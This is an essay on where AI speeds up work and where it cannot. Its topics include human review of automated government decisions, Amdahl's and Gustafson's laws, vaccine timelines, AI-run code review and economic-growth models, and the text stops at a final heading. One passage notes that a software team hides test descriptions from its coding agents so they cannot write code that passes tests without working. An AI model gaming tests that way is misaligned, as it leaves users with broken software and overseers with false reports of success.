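An older Australian case shows how much damage fast official decisions can do. From 2016 the government automatically compared welfare recipients' tax records with their reported income, and demanded repayment unless they could disprove the debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The method was unlawful, and it assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year, which was wrong for anyone with irregular work. In 2020 the government agreed to refund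 about A$720 million. The system didn't use machine learning, and more accurate software would have avoided some of the mistakes. Officials who examined each case before sending a demand would also have caught many of them.

The European Union limits decisions made only by automated means when they have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions such as explicit consent. The European Commission has proposed loosening the rule, but an early compromise draft from the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed on its own (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules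 promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

Britain has moved from a ban on automated decision-making with exceptions to permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change took effect in February 2026 and can save a lot of human work. Suppose officials make 100,000 decisions a year and spend 15 minutes checking each one, which takes 25,000 hours. If they instead review only the decisions that people challenge, spending an hour on each, and people challenge 2 percent of them, the reviews take 2,000 hours. The saving is legitimate only if people who receive wrong decisions know that they can object and are able to.

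### When a signature becomes a formality

A rule that a human must approve each decision achieves little if the human always agrees. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Chambers, a legal publisher, explains that for involvement to be meaningful, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The EU's highest court similarly ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides.

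Human reviewers need time as well as authority. Internal documents that journalists published in 2023 showed that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected with one automated system. That is too little time to review a medical claim, though Cigna said the system handled only routine matters.

Human review also depends on whether disagreeing with the AI takes more work than agreeing. In 2025 DOGE used an AI tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of the US housing department's regulations (Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*). Staff had to justify any disagreement with the tool in writing, which made agreeing easier. Requiring a short written reason for each approval as well would remove this bias, although AI could soon be writing those reasons.

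Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, concludes that agencies should use no more AI than people can check. He would also rule out AI where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but not whether it's consistent with every relevant case. For summaries of public comments, which may number in the thousands, he suggests testing AI on past rules and comparing its summaries with the agency's own.

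Congress shows how AI can produce drafts faster than people can check them. Error-filled AI drafts are overwhelming the lawyers who help write bills for the House of Representatives, according to a Politico investigation summarised in The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*. One consultant said fixing such a draft took longer than writing one from scratch. The lawyers already had little time to spare, since 61 of them prepared more than 30,000 bills in the previous two-year Congress, or about one per lawyer per working day.

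An agency could test whether its reviewers are carefully checking the AI's work by mixing in cases with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. The rate at which reviewers disagree with the AI is a poorer measure, because a low rate could mean either careless reviewers or an accurate system.

### How long the human part has to take

A stage may need a human act and still be short:

| Stage | What a person has to do | What makes it take longer |
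|---|---|---|
| Joining a trial | Listen, ask questions and decide, often within hours or days | Finding suitable patients |
| Ethics review | Read the plan and vote | Repeated reviews at different hospitals |
| Making a US regulation | Decide, and answer significant comments | Drafting, analysis and a comment period of usually 30 to 60 days |
| Sterilisation paid for by Medicaid | Decide | A compulsory wait of 30 days in most cases |

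Getting patients' consent adds to a trial's cost but hardly affects its length, because hospitals can hold the conversations at the same time. If 1,000 patients each need an hour's conversation, that's 1,000 hours of work, but 50 hospitals could each do their share in 20 hours. Ethics review also requires people in both Australia and the United States, yet Australian trials can start many months sooner.

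The same is true of regulations, up to a point. Suppose a rule takes two years, including 60 days for public comments and the usual 30-day wait before it takes effect. If AI made everything else instant, the rule would take three months, an eighth of the original time, and the public would still have 60 days to comment. If officials needed another five months to read, argue and decide, the rule would take eight months, a third of the original time.

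AI could also shorten some of the time the public needs. A small charity could use it to understand a 500-page proposal in an afternoon. But the charity may also need to consult its members or collect evidence, and people sometimes change their minds after hearing from others. The procedure exists to give people time for this, and a quick summary isn't a substitute.

People who want to move faster tend to see human involvement as a convention. According to ProPublica, Justin Ubert, a technology official at the Department of Transportation, told a conference that many people see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that humans would eventually only monitor AI systems dealing with one another. Conventions do change. Researchers can now record consent electronically, and Britain relaxed its limits on automated decisions through ordinary legislation. Coglianese went further in *Administrative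 Law in the Automated State* (2021), suggesting that responsible use of algorithms might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than today's officials do.

Others see these requirements as protection for people with little power, because a step that looks like pure delay to a company may be a participant's only chance to refuse. The campaign group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in federal rule-making (Skerry, 2026). The best argument for this view is that many of the rules followed serious abuses. From 1932 to 1972, American government researchers watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis or giving them effective treatment. The scandal led to the law on which the Common Rule is based.

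The 30-day wait for sterilisation shows why neither view is enough by itself. The US government introduced it in the 1970s after doctors had sterilised poor women, many of them Black or Native American, without proper consent. Many obstetricians now want to change it because women who sign the form too late can miss the chance to have the operation right after giving birth. Women with private insurance don't have to wait. The right to refuse matters as much as it did in the 1970s, but 30 days was always a guess at how much time protects it, and the women affected are the best people to ask whether a shorter wait would do.

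## Reorganising work around the fast stage

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up of a process when one stage gets faster and the others stay the same. When one stage becomes much faster, people often rearrange the other stages or take on bigger jobs, and the law's calculation no longer describes what they gain.

### Bigger jobs in the same time

John Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. In these programs, 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work had to run in sequence, so by Amdahl's formula the machine should have run them only about 110 to 200 times as fast as a single processor. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

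His group got these results by making the problems bigger. People with a faster machine usually choose a finer grid or more time steps until a run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The sequential part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. If p is the share of time spent on the part that becomes s times faster, then

gain in work done = (1 − p) + ps

With p = 0.5 and s = 10, this comes to 5.5, whereas Amdahl's formula gives 1.8.

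The two figures don't conflict, because Amdahl measures p before the improvement and Gustafson measures it afterwards. Suppose an engineer spends half of each day preparing a simulation and half running it, and her computer becomes ten times faster. She can repeat the old job in 0.55 of a day, which is 1.8 times as fast. Or she can keep the same schedule and simulate ten times as much. That larger job would have taken 5.5 days on the old computer, including 5 days of simulation, so p is 0.91 by Amdahl's definition and his formula also gives a speedup of 5.5. Shi (1996) concludes in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical.

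But 5.5 times as much computation may be worth much less than 5.5 times as much to the engineer. Halving the grid spacing of a three-dimensional simulation requires eight times as many points and usually twice as many time steps, so ten times the computation makes the grid only about 1.8 times finer. The reply to Amdahl works only if the extra output is worth having, and the surge in new apps, which added nothing to total use, suggests that it often isn't.

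### When the slow part grows too

Gustafson also needed the slow part to stay the same size. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that in work with AI it usually grows with the job. He treats a task as a series of E decisions. The AI can guess what the person wants in most of them, but a share ν (nu) are novel, and the person has to specify those. Someone also has to check the output, correct mistakes and divide the job into pieces. If these cost c₁, c₂ and c₃ per decision, then

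human effort = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

Better AI reduces the amount in brackets, but a job twice as large still takes twice the effort. If the engineer's preparation grew in proportion to her simulations, she could do only 1.8 times as much in a day, and Gustafson's advantage would disappear.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of decisions are novel and a person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision. With a more accurate AI that corrects most of its own mistakes, the effort falls to 0.36. It can't fall below 0.30 however good the AI becomes, because a person still has to specify the novel decisions.

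Liang acknowledges that he assumed most of this result, and calls the formula "essentially bookkeeping". He says it could fail if one general instruction settles many smaller decisions, or if automatic tests replace some of the checking. He thinks the most likely exception is AI that learns a person's preferences during a job. If the chance that a decision is novel were inversely proportional to the number already made, a job of 1,000 decisions would need only about two and a half times as much specification as a job of 10.

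His evidence is also getting old. In METR's trial, for example, AI made 16 experienced developers 19 percent slower, but they used tools from early 2025. A more basic difficulty is that ν depends partly on how much people care. Someone who wants a quick tool for personal use may accept nearly all of the AI's choices. Liang replies that people discover preferences when they see the result, for example that they don't want an app that is profitable but legally doubtful. That seems right for a company's main product, but less so for a tool someone will use once.

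When one stage gets faster, people can do more of the same work, but they can also run stages in parallel, move effort to the slow stage, remove handovers or replace a stage.

### Running stages in parallel

Vaccines typically take about ten years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Moderna developed its covid-19 vaccine in less than a year. The dates below come from congressional testimony by the company's president, Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*, and from Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020).

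| Date in 2020 | Step | What overlapped with it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna settles the vaccine's genetic sequence, two days after the release of the virus's own | |
| 7 February | First batch for human trials is ready | |
| 16 March | Phase 1 starts | |
| 29 May | Phase 2 starts, with 600 people in total | Preparations for large-scale production |
| July | Phase 3 starts, with 30,000 people | Phase 2 and preparations for production |
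| 30 November | Phase 3 shows 94 percent efficacy | Production |
| 18 December | FDA authorises emergency use | Production |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days from the release of the virus's sequence to authorisation. Software that designed it instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of that time. Most of the gain in speed over an ordinary vaccine came from the stages after design.

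GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies in the American vaccine programme combined trial phases or ran them concurrently, did some animal studies during human trials and started large-scale manufacturing before they had results. But every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people, and the two vaccines authorised in 2020 first went through about two months of safety monitoring.

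Starting one stage before the previous one ends costs money because some of the work turns out to be useless. Suppose a company needs a $300 million factory for a drug that has a 60 percent chance of succeeding in phase 3. If it builds the factory during the trial, it wastes the money 40 percent of the time, which averages $200 million for each drug that succeeds. If better selection raised the chance of success to 90 percent, the waste would fall to $33 million per success. AI that predicts trial results well could therefore save time even if no trial got shorter, because companies could afford to start the next stage early.

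For the covid-19 vaccines, the US government took on much of this risk. It committed up to $955 million to Moderna's development work, and *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs* reports a separate supply deal with the company worth up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to the vaccine programme as a whole. A month later, only two of the programme's six vaccines had authorisation.

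*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) gives a larger figure of $31.9 billion for American public spending on mRNA vaccines up to March 2022. But $29.2 billion of that bought doses, according to CEPR's *Massive Public Investment Made COVID-19 Vaccines Possible*, so the total greatly overstates the cost of the speed itself.

Other medicines would be hard to develop this fast even with the same money. Moderna had spent ten years on its technology and raised over $5 billion. It had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, and had already identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as a good target. The epidemic also shortened phase 3, because enough volunteers caught the virus within a few months to show that the vaccine worked.

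After authorisation, the bottleneck moved to producing vaccines and giving the injections. Moderna's Hoge told Congress in February 2021 that filling vials had recently limited production, so the company was seeking permission to put up to 15 doses in each. One vaccine factory reported waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week. By mid-January, the United States had received 31 million doses but administered only 12 million, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*.

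### Moving effort to the slow stage

If a machine takes over part of a person's work, that person can spend more time on the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the quality of the product is found by multiplying the qualities of the tasks, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

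Suppose a worker divides the day equally among three tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it, and the quality of the finished product is the three task qualities multiplied together. A machine then takes over one task and does it exactly as well as the worker did. The worker now spends half the day on each of the other two instead of a third, so both become 1.5 times as good, and the product becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as good. All of the gain comes from the extra time spent on the remaining tasks.

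The model also implies that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so a firm may have to adopt several tools together before any of them is profitable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, averaging each task's exposure to AI will overstate how many workers lose their jobs.

Real gains are probably smaller than in the example, because a lawyer with 50 percent more time for strategy won't usually produce a strategy that is 50 percent better.

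Demand can also limit the gain. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses Amodei's May 2026 remark that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. If the same number of people did only that tenth all day, they could produce ten times as much, which is also the limit under Amdahl's law. In law, clients would have to want ten times as much work to keep the same number of lawyers busy. Gans notes that they may not, in which case firms would need fewer lawyers.

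The gain from automation depends heavily on which stage improves. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where one worker had to run a circuit-board coating machine, solder cables and inspect finished motors in turn. A robot took over the soldering, so the worker could do the other two jobs while it soldered. The output of that stage rose by an estimated 81 to 99 percent. Over 324 operations, the robot made two mistakes that needed repair, which added only 0.5 percent to production time.

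The paper estimates that the factory's output would rise by about 5 percent, because the total time to make a motor would fall by roughly that much. This is Amdahl's calculation for a stage that took a tenth of the time, but a fall in latency need not raise throughput by the same proportion. Output could rise by much more than 5 percent if the soldering stage was the factory's bottleneck, and might not rise at all if another stage was.

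### Removing handovers

Handing work from one person to another often causes delays. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with covid-19, saved time by removing many of these handovers. Researchers at the University of Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan. In many trials, separate research staff find the patients and collect hundreds of pieces of information about each. In RECOVERY, the doctors and nurses already treating a patient entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the treatment. They filled in one short form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days, and national health records supplied much of the rest.

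The trial announced its result for dexamethasone 89 days after enrolling its first patient. Of the 2,104 patients given the drug, 22.9 percent died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 percent of the 4,321 who received usual care. A trial of a few hundred people could easily have missed an effect this small.

RECOVERY also tested several drugs at once against the same control group. Testing three drugs in separate trials, with 2,000 patients in each group, would need 12,000 patients, but sharing one control group reduces that to 8,000. Within the same few months, RECOVERY showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors were prescribing widely, did not prevent deaths.

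None of this required AI, but it did require thousands of similar patients, an outcome that was clear within a month, and a single health service whose leaders urged hospitals to take part. The drugs were old and had known side effects, so researchers could safely limit the information they collected. A company testing a new molecule would need to record much more.

AI can also remove handovers between people and machines. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does several neighbouring steps in a chain, a person needs to check only the last one. But if any step fails, the AI must repeat the whole chain.

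Suppose a job has three steps, AI succeeds at each with probability q, and checking an attempt takes a person ten minutes. The expected human time is

checking every step: 3 × 10/q minutes

checking only at the end: 10/q³ minutes

If q is 0.9, checking every step takes 33 minutes and checking only at the end takes 14. If q is 0.5, checking only at the end is slower, at 80 minutes compared with 60. It becomes faster once q exceeds 0.58, or 0.77 for a chain of ten steps.

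A firm may therefore gain little from chaining until AI reaches a certain reliability, and then have good reason to reorganise. It may even give AI a step that a person could do faster. Suppose a person could do the middle step by hand in eight minutes, while supervising AI on that step alone would take 11. Doing it by hand would still be slower overall, because it would break the chain and the three steps would take 30 minutes instead of 14.

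The model assumes that checking the final result reveals a mistake anywhere in the chain and takes no longer when the chain is longer. That is reasonable for a program with good tests, but much less so for a scientific report, in which a wrong measurement early on can still lead to a plausible conclusion.

Demirer and colleagues also test the model on data about which tasks people use Anthropic's AI for. They find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones, even when comparing similar steps in different occupations. This fits the theory, but the researchers used a GPT model to order the steps in each occupation, and the data show where people use AI, not how much time chaining saves.

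Handovers between people may take more work as AI makes each person more productive, because everyone's output has to fit with everyone else's. In an example from Liang, the fastest team for a large project shrinks from 100 people to 18 when AI makes each person ten times as productive. The project takes 55 units of time instead of 100. By his formula, it would take 32 if the extra output needed no extra coordination. Liang chose the coordination figures for illustration, so the example shows why small teams may gain most from AI but not how small they should be.

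### Replacing a stage

Replacing a slow stage with a faster one raises the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the overall speedup. Suppose coding takes half of a software project's time, human review a quarter and everything else a quarter. Making coding ten times faster makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast. If automatic tests then replace human review and take a tenth as long, the project becomes 3.1 times as fast as it was originally.

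Some software teams have tried this. *Harness engineering*, a February 2026 post by Ryan Lopopolo for OpenAI, describes a team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. It began with three engineers, who merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per working day. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and human review was optional. The team merged changes quickly and fixed problems later. It spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up poor AI-written code, until it automated much of that work.

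StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to computer systems, went further in the same month and announced that one of its teams didn't allow people to write or review code. The team instead tests the code against descriptions of how a user should be able to use the program. It hides these descriptions from the AI agents that write the code, which makes it harder for them to write code that passes the tests without working properly. The team also built copies of services such as Slack so that it could run many more tests than the real services would allow.

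These accounts show that small teams can work this way, but neither includes the number of defects that reached users before and after the change. OpenAI also sells the coding agent its team used. Both teams started new projects, which suit AI better than old code does.

The company that He and colleagues studied has a better record, because it let AI take over much of the reviewing in an existing business. The share of its pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, but with about three times as many pull requests, a constant share means about three times as many changes undone. Users care about the total, and a team that halved its defect rate while tripling its output would still release 1.5 times as many defects. Companies could learn more by sending a random sample of changes through full human review and comparing how many defects later appeared in those changes and in the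 others.

### The delay before redesign pays

The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories. Edison and Swan introduced their light bulbs in 1879, and power stations opened in New York and London in 1881. Yet the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

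A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, so the work changed little. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories later gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings, and shut down one machine without stopping the rest. Electricity saved some energy, but Devine considers the higher output from the same workers and equipment more important.

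American manufacturing productivity growth accelerated only after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, which David wrote with Gavin Wright, links this to the new kind of factory but rejects a purely technological explanation. Other changes in the 1920s also mattered, so we can't tell from this history how much of the surge came from factory redesign.

AI may involve a similar delay. Demirer and colleagues cite research using American census data which found that firms' productivity fell at first after they adopted AI. But most office work will probably take less than forty years to reorganise. Factory owners had expensive buildings and steam engines that still worked, and often waited until these wore out. In contrast, He's company changed how it reviewed code in about a year. Hospitals, laboratories and chip factories are more like the factories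 of 1900, since they would have to replace buildings and equipment as well as change habits.

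## From single pipelines to economic growth

Slow tasks hold back progress in each field of research, and slow industries hold back the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. Even if AI did nearly all software research, new medicines would still have to wait for trials, and patients can't replace a medicine with more software.

The second bottleneck gets tighter as the fast industries become more productive. Suppose people spend half their money on products whose makers become 10 percent more productive each year, and half on products whose makers improve by 1 percent. Overall productivity grows by 5.5 percent a year at first. With σ = 0.5, the fast products' share of spending falls as they get cheaper, to 29 percent after 20 years and 10 percent after 50. Overall growth therefore drops to 3.6 percent and then to 1.9 percent, although productivity growth hasn't slowed in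 either group.

Computers have followed this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that information technology's share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, while computing power became vastly cheaper.

### Why automation has not sped up growth so far

American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the combustion engine and the internet arrived. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. In a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones suggested that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI might only keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer.

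In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out how continued automation would affect growth when tasks are weak links. Growth stays bounded if some essential tasks always need people, because even unlimited output from the other tasks can't make up for the limited output of these. If machines can do every task in both production and research, growth can become explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising. More machines then produce more goods and ideas, which lead to more and better machines, and a shortage of people no longer limits the process.

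History so far lies between these two cases, because machines have kept taking over tasks without taking over all of them. As they do, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if workers are equally productive at every task, this raises the productivity of labour in proportion to

(1 / share of tasks people still do)^(1/(1 − σ))

If the human share shrinks by 1.7 percent a year and σ is 0.3, labour productivity rises by about 2.4 percent a year (1.7/0.7). A constant rate of automation therefore produces constant growth. Growth accelerates in this model only if machines take over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate.

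### What a free sector would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much richer the economy would be if machines did one group of tasks infinitely well. If s is that group's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, then

new output / old output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s). This is the ceiling from Amdahl's law, except that s is a share of GDP rather than of running time. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. The table gives the increase in output for other values of σ. Its last column assumes, as they do, that half of all labour is cognitive work, which accounts for a third of GDP.

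| σ | Free software | Free cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, so they expect free cognitive labour to raise output by just under a fifth. But the formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, which means the displaced office workers produce nothing else. Benjamin Jones's formula for research accounts for moving money to the slow tasks, which makes its gains larger by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

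If the displaced workers moved to the tasks that still need people, such as nursing and building, and did them equally well, the number of people doing those tasks would double. By the same production function, output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. Retraining that many people would take years, so 19 percent may fairly describe the first effect but not the eventual one.

GDP also misses some of the value of innovation. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's article, suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on growth. A drug that gave people ten more healthy years of retirement might add little to GDP, even though most of them would consider its benefits large.

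### Automation since 1950

The formula for a free sector takes the set of automated tasks as given. Jones and Tonetti ask how much past growth came from machines taking over new tasks. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. The two cost about the same at that point, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. By their estimate, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker when the firm installs it would be about twice as productive as the worker 20 years later.

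They then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity actually grew 1.2 percent a year, or about 2.4-fold over those 73 years. Without new automation it would have risen by at most 12 percent, because the tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvements would hardly have mattered.

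This supports Benjamin Jones's argument that having machines take over more tasks matters more than making them better at the tasks they already do. But it is an accounting exercise and probably overstates what would have happened. If machines could not have taken over new tasks, inventors would have had less reason to improve machines and more reason to help people with their own tasks.

A bigger problem is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti had considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each sector, but thought this would be a major undertaking. They plan to repeat the queries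 many times to see how much the answers vary.

The results depend heavily on those answers. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. The results also depend on σ. The lost growth is at least 57 percent with σ = 0.1 and at least 134 percent with σ = 0.5, and a loss of more than 100 percent would mean that productivity fell.

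Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change, which they already have. In a February 2026 talk, they put automation's contribution to past growth at around half and machines' advantage at 5 points a year, according to Balsinde's summary, *Past Automation and Future AI*. It seems safe to conclude that automation contributed a great deal to past growth, but not that it contributed 87 percent.

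### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that part of the economy's output goes to research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. As this continues, people do a shrinking share of the tasks.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model reaches infinite income because it leaves out whatever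 would stop the process, so this result isn't a forecast.

The second simulation starts with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it describes an economy whose growth has already departed from its past pattern. Charles Jones gave somewhat higher figures in his May talk, with growth in the faster case reaching 13 percent.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly automation feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ (phi), for which they give the approximation

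Φ ≈ [0.5 + x/(1 − σ)] / 3

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's own work, and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in percent. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at a steady rate, which can still be high. The next table applies the approximation to other values.

| Human tasks taken over each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
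|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the measured rate) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The exact value for private business is 0.95, so close to 1 that a small error could change the outcome. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is a fifth too low, growth in this economy would eventually become explosive. If the estimate is twice the true rate, the economy would remain far from explosive growth.

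Jones and Tonetti ran the first simulation under three assumptions: people always do 3 percent of tasks, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so the early slowness is less sensitive to these assumptions than the long-run outcome is. Even if the economy is heading for a growth explosion, measured growth may therefore give little sign of it for decades.

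### An explosion within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth could be far faster. Their model has several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

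An example with invented numbers shows why links between sectors matter. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software lets AI improve software by a further 0.8 percent. Each round is smaller than the last, so the acceleration dies out. But suppose the same improvement also makes chips 0.3 percent better, and each 1 percent improvement in chips improves software by another 0.8 percent. Better chips then add 0.24 percent, which brings the total to 1.04 percent, and each round is larger than the one before.

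In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, at which growth becomes infinite.

The 5 percent figure is easy to accept. Full automation of software research is a much stronger assumption, since even the leading AI companies are still far from it. The six years also seem to start once that research is fully automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti's simulations start from an economy in which people still do many of the tasks. The two dates are therefore closer than they look, though still decades apart.

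The six-year timeline is hard to believe in full because some stages are physical. At the pace of TSMC's first Arizona factory, a country couldn't finish two chip factories one after the other in that time. Better software could spread without new factories, but explosive growth across the whole economy could not last long without them.

An earlier piece, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists and gives rough odds for each loop, based on judgement. It puts the chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, better chip technology at 65 percent and the production of more chips at 80 percent. The two chip loops have higher odds, but their progress is delayed by the need for factories.

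### What separates the two models

The most important difference is the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti take it from history, in which machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Davidson and colleagues instead begin with a field in which no human tasks remain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI progress as expanding the set of AI research tasks that AI can do, so automation in that field could be much faster than the historical rate. Most of the economy, unlike AI research, doesn't happen on computers, so automation there could still be slow.

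The papers also differ in how they treat the elasticity of substitution, σ. Jones and Tonetti justify a low value with studies of how easily machines replace workers in general, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these estimates are an upper limit on σ because they also capture the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Their baseline is therefore at the low end of a range over which Φ varies greatly. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, so a lower σ raises the speed required.

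The two models also treat spillovers between fields differently. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every kind of machine at once, so better AI can speed up AI research only by first raising the output of the whole economy, including its weak links. In Davidson and colleagues' network, software research can benefit directly from its own progress and then speed up other fields.

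*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes this objection to an early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Coey argues that a model with only one kind of idea can't represent AI that improves itself. He also expects companies to aim research at the bottlenecks, because removing them would bring enormous rewards.

That second point is weaker than it seems, since companies have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks. The historical rate of 1.7 percent already reflects their efforts. It would underestimate the future rate only if AI made those efforts much more effective. Coey thinks AI may do so, because it could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better hypotheses.

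Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at a task, so this change would matter mainly because companies can copy software faster than they can build other equipment. Finally, Coey suggests that AI may help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. A nurse with a good AI assistant might look after more patients even if no machine could do her job. In the model, by contrast, a better computer doesn't make anyone more productive at a task that people still do.

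Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. The late-March version of the paper contains the computer-industry simulation, which allows for much faster progress, but it still has only one stock of ideas.

The blog Bayesian Investor differs from Jones and Tonetti almost only on timing. Its author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He notes that the data behind the historical estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. This is a fair criticism of the 1.7 percent figure, but developing a capable robot is only the first step in a pipeline. Denain and Rivière's production estimates suggest that factories would need years to build enough robots to replace most workers.

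Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. This is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, because an economy run entirely by machines can build more of everything it needs. But their model has no land or natural resources. If energy or minerals became scarce, they would be a new weak link, and σ would again determine how much they held back the rest of the economy.

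### A ceiling or a race

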